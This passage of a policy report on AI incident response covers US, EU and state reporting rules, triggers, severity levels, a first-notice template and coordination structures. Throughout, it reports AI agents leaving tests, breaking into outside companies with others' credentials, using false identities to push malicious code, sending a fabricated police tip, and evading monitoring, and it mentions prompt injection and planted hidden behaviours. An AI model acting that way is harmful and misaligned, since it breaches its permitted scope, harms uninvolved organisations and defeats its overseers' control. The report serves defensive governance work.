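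Banking is a more discouraging example. In June 2008 the European Union's supervisors, central banks and finance ministries signed a memorandum on handling a cross-border banking crisis. Within months Fortis, a bank with large operations in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, was close to collapse. The three governments began with a joint rescue, but days later the Dutch state bought the Dutch businesses and the bank broke up along national lines. The memorandum had no legal force, and each government was spending its own taxpayers' money.

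International standards adopted in 2011 call for a crisis group and a cooperation agreement for each of the world's most important banks. Drafters of an AI incident protocol could add a similar annex for each large developer, listing where it runs tests, which cloud providers it uses and which authority would lead the response. They should not expect authorities to follow the annex if an incident puts one country's hospitals at risk and was caused by another country's most valuable company.

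The US–China channel is much less developed. Both governments announced it in late September 2026. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the Americans wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese wrote "AI". In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still creating the direct link, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

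President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen that month. He announced afterwards that they would set "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent added that the leaders wanted humans involved in any major military decision, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Neither statement specified how the incident channel would work. The next round of official talks was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

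In October, the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, called for agreement on the missing details, namely which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if a side fails to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that both governments would first need domestic systems that make their major AI companies report serious incidents. Domestic reporting matters most, since a hotline is useless if the official responsible for it first learns of an incident from the press.

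Even a bare channel could help prevent retaliation for an accident. If American AI agents reached a Chinese power company, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack, and it is unclear how Washington would persuade it otherwise. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this danger in an article quoted by The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A quick message would give Beijing a reason to wait before retaliating, though Beijing would need supporting evidence to believe it.

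In the United States, confidentiality makes a different set of arrangements hard to judge. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc". Six companies signed the public White House accord the following month. It is unclear whether that accord replaced the August measures or operates alongside them, and affected organisations cannot rely on a procedure if they cannot confirm that it exists.

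### Why a developer might refuse to sign

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how organisations would respond together if prevention failed. He attributes this to incentives. Preparedness benefits many organisations a little, but the burden falls on the few that must slow development or pay for standby staff, so each has a reason to leave it to the others.

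Suppose five developers would each spend $2 million a year on a protocol that prevents $30 million of damage a year. After the combined cost of $10 million, society would gain $20 million. But if $25 million of the damage would have fallen on outsiders, the developers would save only $5 million between them, or $1 million each. Each developer would then lose $1 million a year by signing, despite the overall gain to society.

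Liability can correct developers' incentives by making them pay for the damage they cause, but it also makes disclosure riskier, since each notice may help a claimant. Signing a protocol adds a risk that developers who don't sign avoid, because a court might treat any departure from the protocol as evidence of negligence.

Mengesha adds that companies value ambiguity. Written triggers limit what managers can do later, while vague commitments let them bargain with regulators and rivals. A developer may also fear revealing to a competitor how its tests work, or sending far more warnings than it receives.

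He probably exaggerates the obstacle to a modest protocol. A contact list and a routine for comparing credentials cost little compared with training a large model, and the benefits are not always spread across many parties. OpenAI itself would have gained from an earlier credential match with Hugging Face. His argument applies better to expensive promises, such as stopping a profitable model while another company investigates.

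### Whether filed response plans would be enough

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible AI emergencies, chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for these scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans, point out gaps and suggest changes. Access to the plans themselves could be restricted if necessary.

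He would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts. Organisations might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The bond would make a promise somewhat more credible, but it would also encourage companies to file triggers so high or vague that nobody could prove they had been reached.

Mengesha's argument relies partly on an experiment in which Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had players contribute to a common fund to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much they needed to contribute. Mengesha writes that uncertainty about a disaster's consequences has the same effect, but an earlier experiment by the same researchers found that players still cooperated when only the size of the loss was uncertain. The registry would reduce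 developers' uncertainty about what others intend to do, not about where the dangerous threshold lies, so the experiment supports the proposal only indirectly.

Suppose that before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had filed a plan to stop any test whose agents reached the internet and to warn every organisation it knew they had entered, and Hugging Face had filed a plan to remove intruders, cancel stolen credentials, call the police and publish a notice. If OpenAI had followed its plan in May or June, it might have prevented the breach. By 17 July, however, Hugging Face had already done everything in its plan and OpenAI knew of no organisation to warn, so the two companies would still have been investigating separately.

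A good reviewer might have noticed beforehand that neither plan included a place to compare traces. To fix that, both companies would have to use the same format, send the traces to the same place and check for matches, which would amount to a shared procedure.

Filing alone works better when one organisation can adjust to another. If an evaluator's plan says it will save its logs within ten minutes of an alarm, a cloud provider that has read the plan can wait ten minutes before cutting the connection. They need no further agreement as long as the evaluator follows its plan. Filing fails where both sides must choose the same method, because each may switch to the other's method and leave them mismatched again.

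Mengesha acknowledges that organisations may file plans they cannot or will not carry out, and that a full registry may create false confidence. He still argues that an imperfect mechanism soon is better than a perfect one later. That holds if people rehearse and correct the plans, and his minimum version includes regular exercises. Without rehearsal, a registry could fill up with the reassuring documents that Lee Clarke described.

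Another problem with the registry is that the hospital supplier is unlikely to file a plan for an AI emergency it has never imagined. A sector agency could file one on behalf of hospitals and their suppliers, with a telephone number that is answered at night. Drafters could use the filed plans as a record of what each organisation is prepared to do, but they would still have to write the steps that connect the plans.

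## Setting the triggers and meeting the legal deadlines

A response plan starts only when somebody decides that an event is serious enough. The condition that obliges a party to start it is called the trigger. Drafters are not entirely free to choose the trigger, because several laws already set triggers and deadlines that companies must still meet during a joint response.

### What the law already requires

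The table lists the main AI reporting rules, then two US rules on cyber incidents. Its last column matters because most of the agents in the 2026 incidents were running in tests, and some of the models had never been released. The California and New York laws apply to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Does it cover internal-only models? |
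|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU AI Office and sometimes national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Unclear if the company never releases the model |
| Safety chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI code | Developers that signed it, to the same authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | It covers development as well as release, with the same doubt about models that stay internal |
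| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers, to a state office for AI | 72 hours | Probably, since it follows California's definitions closely |
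| US critical infrastructure rule, known as CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Operators of critical infrastructure, to CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | The model's status is irrelevant |
| US securities rules | Listed companies, to the public | Four business days after deciding that a cyber incident is material | The model's status is irrelevant |

Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. A developer that does business there should copy the deadline from the enacted text into its protocol rather than assume it matches California's or New York's.

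The EU code gives the most detailed timetable. After the initial report, a developer updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The code is voluntary, but a developer that ignores it must show that it complies with Article 55 in another way. Article 73 is less useful for incidents like those of 2026 because it concerns products in sensitive uses, such as medical devices, and the main duties for such products do not apply yet.

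California's law covers fewer incidents than its wording first suggests. It requires a report of a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

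A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Nobody was physically hurt in the Hugging Face breach, so only the deception clause could plausibly apply. Lawyers could argue for weeks over whether agents that used a forbidden message board were deceiving OpenAI. A developer's agents can therefore break into another company without clearly creating a duty to report to California.

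The law does give the state some information about unreleased models. Large developers must send the emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries help officials understand the risk, but they are far too infrequent for responding to an incident.

### When the deadline starts running

The event that starts a deadline often matters more than the number of hours allowed. California's deadline runs from discovery of the incident, and the EU code's runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. New York's governor described that state's deadline as 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred. Under the securities rules, a company's four days begin only after it decides that the incident matters to investors.

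CIRCIA has the most useful trigger for a protocol. Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* explains that the 72-hour reporting period starts when a company reasonably believes a reportable incident has occurred, which requires some facts but much less than a finished investigation. If the period started only once the company was certain, it could delay the deadline by investigating slowly.

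In the Medicare case, OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, so a 72-hour limit running from reasonable belief would have expired by 15 August, 26 days before the company emailed Services Australia. A limit running from the completion of OpenAI's inquiries might not have started when it sent that email.

The final CIRCIA rule is still pending. CISA sent it to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the review was unfinished on 11 November. CISA has estimated that the rule could cover about 316,000 organisations, though the final text may change that number.

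Until then, American companies face different deadlines under different rules. *Cyber Reporting Considerations* (Joe, 2025) lists 72 hours for defence contractors and for firms under New York's financial regulator, and up to 60 days for breaches of health information. Many contracts between businesses also require notice within 24 to 72 hours, according to National Law Review's *Cyber Incident Response*. SC Media's *One report, many missions*, an opinion piece, argues that a company should be able to send one complete report to CISA and leave the government to pass it on. This would save responders time, if CISA forwards the report quickly enough for the other agencies to act.

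### The FRONTIER Act and a proposed 24-hour rule

Congress may replace some of the state rules. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, and it would set national standards for incident reporting (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

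As of 1 December, Representative Lori Trahan might advance her rewrite of the bill without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must start again in the next Congress. Drafters should therefore plan for the state deadlines.

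The June discussion draft behind the bill indicates what a federal rule might contain. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft set the same deadlines as California, 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it also used California's thresholds for catastrophic risk, 50 people and $1 billion. Neither the introduced bill nor Trahan's rewrite has to keep those terms. The Vanguard USA reports that a separate Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents.

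Ortega (2025) proposes a much stricter rule in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model cannot help a person without security training to find and exploit a software flaw. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to tell a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause and require other developers to fix the same weakness.

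Ortega takes this design from American rules on nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which also provide for reporting events that have not yet hurt anyone. Because the definition refers to evidence about safety, a developer would not have to wait for an injury before reporting. The weakness is that the developer writes the claims, so a company that claimed less would have less to report unless the agency reviewed the case and rejected vague claims.

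The proposal covers only incidents from publicly released systems. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too, but as proposed, the rule would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because the agents were taking an internal test.

### The ten practices of October 2026

The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 have nearly the opposite coverage. CISA says they are aimed particularly at powerful agents that companies have not yet released, which often have some safeguards removed. The document calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, regardless of how intelligent it is, because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use the term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

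| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls on what agents can reach. 2. Staff and procedures that are ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity. 4. Testing and protecting the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and keeping evidence. 6. Stopping the activity |
| Recover | 7. Checking containment before agents restart |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties. 9. Notifying government. 10. Informing the public |

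NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident broadly. Their definition requires significant uninstructed actions that breach the operator's limits, but those limits can be implicit, so an operator need not have written a rule against breaking into other companies. The incident may stay inside the operator's own systems, and it need not involve hacking. The agencies give unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders as examples.

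A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. People often misplace the boundary by calling anything that did no damage a near-miss. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, reports that agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs and that investigators found no resulting harm.

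Under the agencies' definition, the attempt on the software project looks like a control incident because the agent acted, even though the attempt failed. A near-miss would be an engineer finding an open route to the internet before any agent used it.

The definition excludes actions caused by an adversary. If a criminal hides a command in a web page, and an agent reads it and breaks into a hospital supplier, the agencies treat the break-in as instructed. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. They do the same when a model acts on a hidden behaviour that somebody deliberately planted in it. The distinction makes sense for learning from incidents, because an agent that goes beyond its task by itself needs a different remedy from one that followed a criminal's command.

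It works badly as a trigger, however, because the supplier sees the same stolen credentials in both cases, and the developer may need days to find out why the agent acted. NIST's main guidance on incident response may have the same problem. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. A responder would not know at first which part to use.

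Some of Anthropic's incidents are hard to classify for a different reason. TechRadar notes that the models in the company's misconfigured tests had been told they were in an offline simulation. A model that attacks what it believes is a simulated target is arguably following instructions. The agencies would probably still count such a case, because their examples include exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error, but a protocol should not leave the parties to argue the point during an incident.

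### Whether the practices serve victims

The details of the practices strengthen TechRadar's objection that they are not written for the organisations the agents reach. The document lists the model, the software around it, the machine and the network as the layers for operators to monitor. It omits the accounts and access tokens through which a victim would usually notice an intruder. Another practice is for the operator to cancel the credentials it controls, which leaves the victim to cancel the rest.

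The three reporting practices partly address this. According to National Law Review's summary of practice 8, operators should notify every party whose systems the agents compromised or exploited, including those used only to reach another target. Operators should also give the victims' responders timelines and transcripts, which Hugging Face would have found very useful in July. The document separately recommends that operators create channels for outsiders to report incidents, so a victim that suspects a developer should have somewhere to call.

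Practice 9 puts legally required reports to CISA and law enforcement first. After those, the agencies ask for voluntary reports of control incidents and near-misses to the AI centres at NIST and NSA, which should focus on what the agents did without permission and why. Practice 10 covers sharing information with the public.

The reply to TechRadar is therefore correct that the document includes affected parties, but it includes them only as people to notify. Practice 8 is voluntary, so a victim cannot enforce it, and it does not explain how a company with no AI staff should respond when notified. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. If courts adopt that view, ignoring practice 8 could become expensive. A joint protocol can strengthen the practice immediately by adding a deadline and a named contact.

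### One trigger from several definitions

These rules cover different things. California's mostly cover injuries, the agencies' cover uninstructed actions, Ortega's cover weakened safety claims and CIRCIA's cover damage to an organisation's systems. Participants in NIST's May workshop wanted consistent terms for classifying incidents and common formats for reporting them, according to ExecutiveGov, but protocol drafters can't wait for governments to agree.

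They can write one operational trigger that is easier to meet than the legal ones, and sort out the legal duties after the response has begun. A party would start the protocol when it reasonably believes that any of these things has happened:

- An AI agent that it develops, tests or hosts has acted on a system, account or person outside the agent's permitted scope, or has used credentials that its operator did not provide.
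- Software that behaves like an AI agent has entered its systems, and it cannot tell who is running it.
- Somebody has stolen or altered the weights of a frontier model, or an agent has deceived or disabled the monitoring meant to control it.

The wording leaves out the agent's motive, any adversary and the amount of harm because nobody knows these in the first hour. It mentions people as well as systems because some incidents involve no intrusion. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July and that nobody detected this for 72 days. The condition about unidentified software lets a victim start the protocol, which Hugging Face could have done as soon as it recognised that agents were behind the intrusion into its systems.

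This trigger would miss some incidents that the laws cover. If a chatbot's advice contributed to a death, the developer might have to report it to regulators in Brussels, but there would be no intruder to contain and little for a cloud provider to do. The developer's lawyers need a separate list of legal triggers and should check it whether or not the protocol has started.

### The nuclear event scale and the WHO's four questions

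Once the parties decide that something has happened, they have to decide how serious it is. The international nuclear event scale, which the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced in 1990, has seven levels. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Experts rate an event by its effects on people and the environment, its effects on the barriers inside the plant, and the loss of safety systems.

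That last measure means the scale can also rate near-disasters. In 1989 a fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain disabled several safety systems but released no radioactive material, and it is rated level 3. An AI scale that counted only damage would have rated the agents' first unauthorised access to the internet in May at zero.

The nuclear scale is meant to tell the public how serious an event is, and its manual warns against using it to direct an emergency response. At Fukushima, Japan's authorities provisionally rated the accident at level 4 on 12 March 2011, then raised it to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April as they learned more about the damage and the releases. Waiting for a final rating before warning the neighbours would have delayed the warning by a month.

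The World Health Organization solves the earlier problem of when to tell others about an event that nobody yet understands. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the WHO of a few diseases, such as smallpox, whenever they appear. For other events, officials answer four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
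- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment, even if officials have not yet identified the disease. Countries should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so the whole process should take no more than three days.

The instrument also treats notifying an outbreak and declaring an emergency as separate steps. Guinea told the WHO about its Ebola outbreak in March 2014, and the WHO declared an international emergency in August. A low threshold for notices does not, by itself, create alarm. It also does not guarantee a quick response, since the world took months after Guinea's notice to respond on the scale the outbreak needed.

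For AI incidents, the WHO's approach is the better model for a trigger because it relies on questions that people can answer with incomplete facts. The trigger proposed above has a lower threshold, requiring only one yes, because a shared call between companies is less disruptive than an international health alert. Levels like those for nuclear events are more useful after the trigger, for deciding how much effort to put into the response.

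### Severity levels that lead to action

A severity level is of little use unless it changes how people respond. The US *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* uses a shared scale for cyber incidents that links severity to the urgency of the response, the seniority of the officials who coordinate it and the resources they commit. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend severity scores for control incidents too, but list the scoring as future work.

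The levels below illustrate how a joint protocol could fill that gap. "Coordinator" means the body the parties have chosen to receive notices.

| Level | What the parties believe has happened | Who hears, and how soon | Comparable event in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A control failed, but no agent used the gap | Coordinator, in a monthly summary | An open internet route found in time (invented) |
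| 1 | Agents broke a limit inside their operator's own systems | Coordinator, within 24 hours | The scanning of OpenAI's research network in June |
| 2 | Agents reached an outside system or person, without a known break-in | Coordinator, within one hour; the affected organisation, the same day | The posts on public wikis |
| 3 | Agents broke into an outside system or used an outsider's credentials | Coordinator and affected organisation, within one hour | Hugging Face; the Medicare portal |
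| 4 | Lives or essential services are in danger, or agents are spreading and nobody can stop them | Everyone, including emergency services, at once | None publicly known |

Deadlines set in hours run from the point of reasonable belief. If the affected organisation is unknown, its one-hour deadline starts when the developer identifies the organisation. An organisation that finds an unidentified agent in its own systems starts at level 3.

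Staff should start at the highest level the known facts make plausible, and lower it if the evidence allows. Under this rule, the OpenAI team that saw forbidden internet access on 26 May would have started at level 2. The event belonged at level 3, because agents were also using other people's Hugging Face tokens that day, but even level 2 would have required a message to someone outside the company within an hour.

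Each level also needs a rule for missing information. If nobody can establish within a fixed time, say four hours, whether agents broke in, the parties should treat the event as a break-in. Otherwise incidents would stay classified at a low level when an organisation investigates them badly. The parties should expect to revise the boundaries between levels, since they have only a few months of incidents to judge them by.

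### How likely an incident must be before notice pays

Even a short early warning creates work. Engineers have to stop other work, lawyers may want to read the warning, and the receiver has to search its logs. How sure should a developer be before sending one?

Suppose that every notice costs $50,000 in total, whether or not the alarm turns out to be true, and that an early notice of a real incident prevents $4 million of damage. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any real incident. If *p* is the probability that the incident is real, notice pays when

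*p* × $4,000,000 > $50,000,

which means when *p* is above 1.25 per cent. At exactly that probability, the parties would send 80 notices for each real incident, and 79 would be false alarms. They would spend $4 million on notices to save $4 million.

The calculation changes if the developer pays the whole cost but most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose the developer gains only 2 per cent of the saving, or $80,000. Notice then pays for the developer when

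*p* × $80,000 > $50,000,

which means when *p* is above 62.5 per cent. At any probability between 1.25 and 62.5 per cent, a developer that considers only its own interest stays silent although a warning would be worth sending. It need not be hiding anything. It may simply prefer to investigate until it is fairly sure.

The thresholds depend on what the $50,000 covers. If the cost arises only when the alarm is false, perhaps because false alarms damage a developer's reputation, the thresholds become 1.23 per cent for everyone together and 38.5 per cent for the developer, which are still far apart.

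Fines narrow this gap, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation such as failing to report. If a fine of that size were certain, staying silent about a real incident would cost the developer $1,080,000, including its share of the damage, and its threshold would fall to about 4.6 per cent. If the state discovered only one unreported incident in ten, the threshold would be about 28 per cent. The fine also concerns only reports to the state about incidents that meet its narrow definition, so it gives a developer little reason to call a hospital supplier.

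Making notices cheaper might do more for early warning than raising the penalty. If an engineer could send a short message, in a format agreed in advance, for $2,000, the developer's threshold would be 2.5 per cent even without a fine.

The main objection to a low threshold is that recipients will stop reading the notices. National Law Review's advice on cyber incidents warns that notifying a customer with few facts and no timeline can be counterproductive. If half of all notices went unread until it was too late, the expected saving would halve and the threshold would double to 2.5 per cent. That is still low, but it would rise further if recipients neglected a larger share of notices as the number grew. Sending uncertain notices to a coordinator, which passes on only those that match another report, would spare most organisations the false alarms.

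Drafters should use the calculation beforehand to choose observable triggers, such as the use of an unknown credential, so that an on-call engineer doesn't have to estimate a probability during an incident. People are bad at telling a 1 per cent chance from a 5 per cent chance, and the OpenAI staff who let the test continue in June might well have given a low estimate. Drafters can later count how many notices proved true. If almost none did, the trigger is too loose.

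### The deadlines in the Irish case

In the Irish case, the agents get in at 02:00 UTC on Saturday. The supplier's alarm comes at 09:00 and the developer's at 11:00. The deadlines in the table run from those alarms, which is the cautious reading. The table assumes New York's law is in force and includes the EU's general rules on cyber incidents and personal data, which may bind the supplier.

| Due (UTC) | Who must report | Duty | When it applies |
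|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday 09:00 | Supplier | Early warning to Ireland's cyber authority, 24 hours | If the incident is significant and the EU's NIS2 directive, as Irish law applies it, covers the supplier |
| Sunday 11:00 | Developer | Californian notice, 24 hours | If the event is a critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Monday 11:00 | Developer | EU code, 2 days | If it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure |
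| Tuesday 09:00 | Supplier | Fuller report under NIS2, 72 hours | As for the early warning |
| Tuesday 09:00 | Supplier | Report to Ireland's data protection authority, 72 hours | If the supplier controls personal data that the agents reached, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk |
| Tuesday 11:00 | Developer | New York report, 72 hours | If it meets that state's definition |
| Thursday 11:00 | Developer | EU code, 5 days | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model |
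| Sunday, 15 days after the alarm | Developer | Californian report; EU code for other serious harm | If it meets either definition |

If the supplier only handles patient data on behalf of hospitals, it must tell the hospitals without undue delay, and each hospital then has its own 72-hour deadline. The evaluator and the cloud provider have no duty under the AI laws listed here, although both hold evidence that the others need. EU rules on counting time can extend some deadlines that fall over a weekend, but an emergency procedure should ignore those extensions because agents keep running through the weekend.

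If the developer's lawyers decide that an alarm does not yet count as discovery, the developer's deadlines run from when staff confirm the incident. If staff confirm it only at 10:00 on Monday, all of these deadlines fall 47 hours later, and the earliest becomes 10:00 on Tuesday.

Most of the developer's rows may never apply, because nobody has been hurt, hospitals are still working and the agents may not have deceived anyone. The five-day deadline in the EU code is the most likely to apply, if the code covers a model still in testing. The supplier has earlier deadlines than the developer and knows less about what is happening. Its early warning must state whether it suspects a malicious act, and on Sunday morning the supplier would probably say that it does.

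The earliest legal deadline falls 31 hours after the agents got in. None of the reports in the table goes from the developer to the supplier. Under the illustrative levels, the supplier would call Ireland's cyber authority by 10:00 on Saturday if it recognised that an agent might be responsible, and the developer would notify the coordinator by noon if its alarm showed an outside break-in. If the authority had passed on the supplier's report by then, the coordinator could compare the two reports 21 hours before the first legal deadline.

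## Notifying the other parties and sharing information

The Saturday morning calls in the Irish case are only useful if somebody answers them and has good reason to believe the caller.

### Contacts and proof of identity

Every party needs a telephone number that someone answers at any hour. It should belong to a role, such as an incident desk, because people take holidays and change jobs. Staffing one desk day and night takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sickness. A large developer can afford that, but the hospital supplier probably can't, so it could list an on-call engineer's phone or pay a security firm to answer.

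The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is an international association whose members handle cyber incidents. Its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) recommends that software companies publish a security email address and web page, name a dedicated contact for their suppliers and business customers, and avoid relying on any one person or channel. These are sensible minimums, but an incident involving AI agents inside a network warrants a telephone call, followed by the details in writing.

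The receiver must also check that the caller is genuine. A criminal could ring the hospital supplier, claim to be the developer and ask for the supplier's logs. Recognising the caller's voice proves little, because software can imitate it. An AI agent could also attempt the deception itself. In the UK's tests, one used false identities to pressure a software maintainer. The simplest defence is to hang up and call back on the number in the protocol's directory, never on one supplied in the message. Core members can also exchange cryptographic keys in advance and use them to sign messages.

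The supplier won't have the directory, but it can find the Irish authority's number on the authority's website and ask the authority to confirm the caller's identity. Meanwhile, it can search its own logs for the account name the caller gave, because a search won't disclose anything or disrupt any system. It should not hand over records or disconnect a hospital's system at an unverified caller's request.

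The parties also need a fallback channel that doesn't depend on their normal systems. In July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters before responders stopped them. An agent with that kind of access might be able to read or disrupt a company's email. Mobile phones and a conference line from a separate provider would be enough, along with a paper copy of the directory.

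### The first notice

A first notice should take about ten minutes to write. Fixed headings make it quicker, as they do in METHANE, the emergency services' reporting format. The table's left column lists the minimum contents, and the right column gives the developer's message in the Irish case. "TLP:AMBER" is a standard mark that limits who may read the message.

| Heading | Developer's first notice to the coordinator |
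|---|---|
| Reference and mark | Case D-1, notice 1. TLP:AMBER. You may pass the identifiers to any organisation that may be affected. |
| Time sent | Saturday, 11:40 UTC |
| Sender | Developer's incident desk. Call back on the directory number. |
| Known | Since 02:00 UTC, agents in a test at our evaluator have connected to a network outside the test. Our monitor flagged this at 11:00. At least one login used a credential that neither we nor the evaluator supplied. |
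| Suspected | The network belongs to a company in Ireland (fairly likely). The agents copied files (possible). |
| Not known | The owner of the network. Whether the agents reached personal data or essential services. Why they left the test. |
| Still happening? | Assume yes. We have asked the evaluator to stop the test, and it has not confirmed. |
| Identifiers | One account name, two internet addresses and a fingerprint of the credential, in the attached file. |
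| Request | Check for matching reports and tell us whom to call. Please acknowledge by 11:55. |
| Next update | 12:40 UTC, even if nothing has changed |

Only what staff have seen in their records belongs under "Known". The log shows an unfamiliar credential, but the claim that the agents stole it is an inference, even if a likely one. Listing the unknowns makes readers less likely to fill the gaps with the most familiar explanation, as Hugging Face's responders did when they assumed that somebody had attacked them on purpose. The notice leaves out the model's name and any view on blame, because the coordinator can find a match without them and lawyers could spend hours on both.

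The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The sender telephones the coordinator, reads out the notice and sends the written copy.
2. The coordinator calls back to check the sender's identity.
3. Within 15 minutes a person acknowledges the notice, repeats the main points and says who will handle it. An automatic reply doesn't count.
4. If no acknowledgement comes, the sender tries the fallback channel, and after another 15 minutes calls the next organisation on the list.
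5. The coordinator compares the identifiers with other reports and calls anyone who may be affected.
6. The sender gives numbered updates at the promised times.

FIRST also recommends acknowledging every message. A reasonable starting schedule for updates is hourly while agents may be running, every four hours until the parties agree that the intrusion is over, and daily after that. Each update should state what has changed and withdraw any suspicion that proved wrong. Updates should go out even when nothing has changed, because otherwise a receiver can't tell whether there is no news or the channel has failed, and they should be numbered so that receivers can notice if one is missing.

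### Chain, web and hub

The seven parties in the Irish case could pass on messages in three ways. In a chain, each party tells the next. In a web, everyone contacts everyone else. In a hub, all messages go through a coordinator.

| Arrangement | Links among seven parties | Most steps between any two | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 6 | 6 | One missed call cuts off everybody further along |
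| Web | 21 | 1 | Nobody can keep track of who knows what |
| Hub | 6 | 2 | If the coordinator fails, every link fails |

A chain of phone calls is the worst choice for urgent news. If the chain has six calls and each takes 20 minutes, the last party hears after two hours. If each call also has a 90 per cent chance of getting through, the last party has a 53 per cent chance (0.9⁶) of hearing at all.

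CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the handling of software flaws for decades, concludes that direct contact between every pair of parties doesn't scale well. Connecting *n* parties this way takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so twenty parties would need 190. They would need only 19 if one of them acted as coordinator, or 20 if an outside body did.

A hub also protects secrets, because each conversation has only two participants. But according to CERT/CC, the coordinator can easily become a bottleneck when a case gets busy. CERT/CC used to run most cases through a hub and has since moved towards a shared channel, where all the parties can read the same messages.

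If a coordinator can't be reached 5 per cent of the time, adding a second would reduce the chance that neither can be reached to 0.25 per cent, provided the two fail independently. They won't if both use the same cloud provider and the incident takes it down. FIRST advises several coordinators working together to choose one to lead, because confusion between them can result in somebody publishing too soon.

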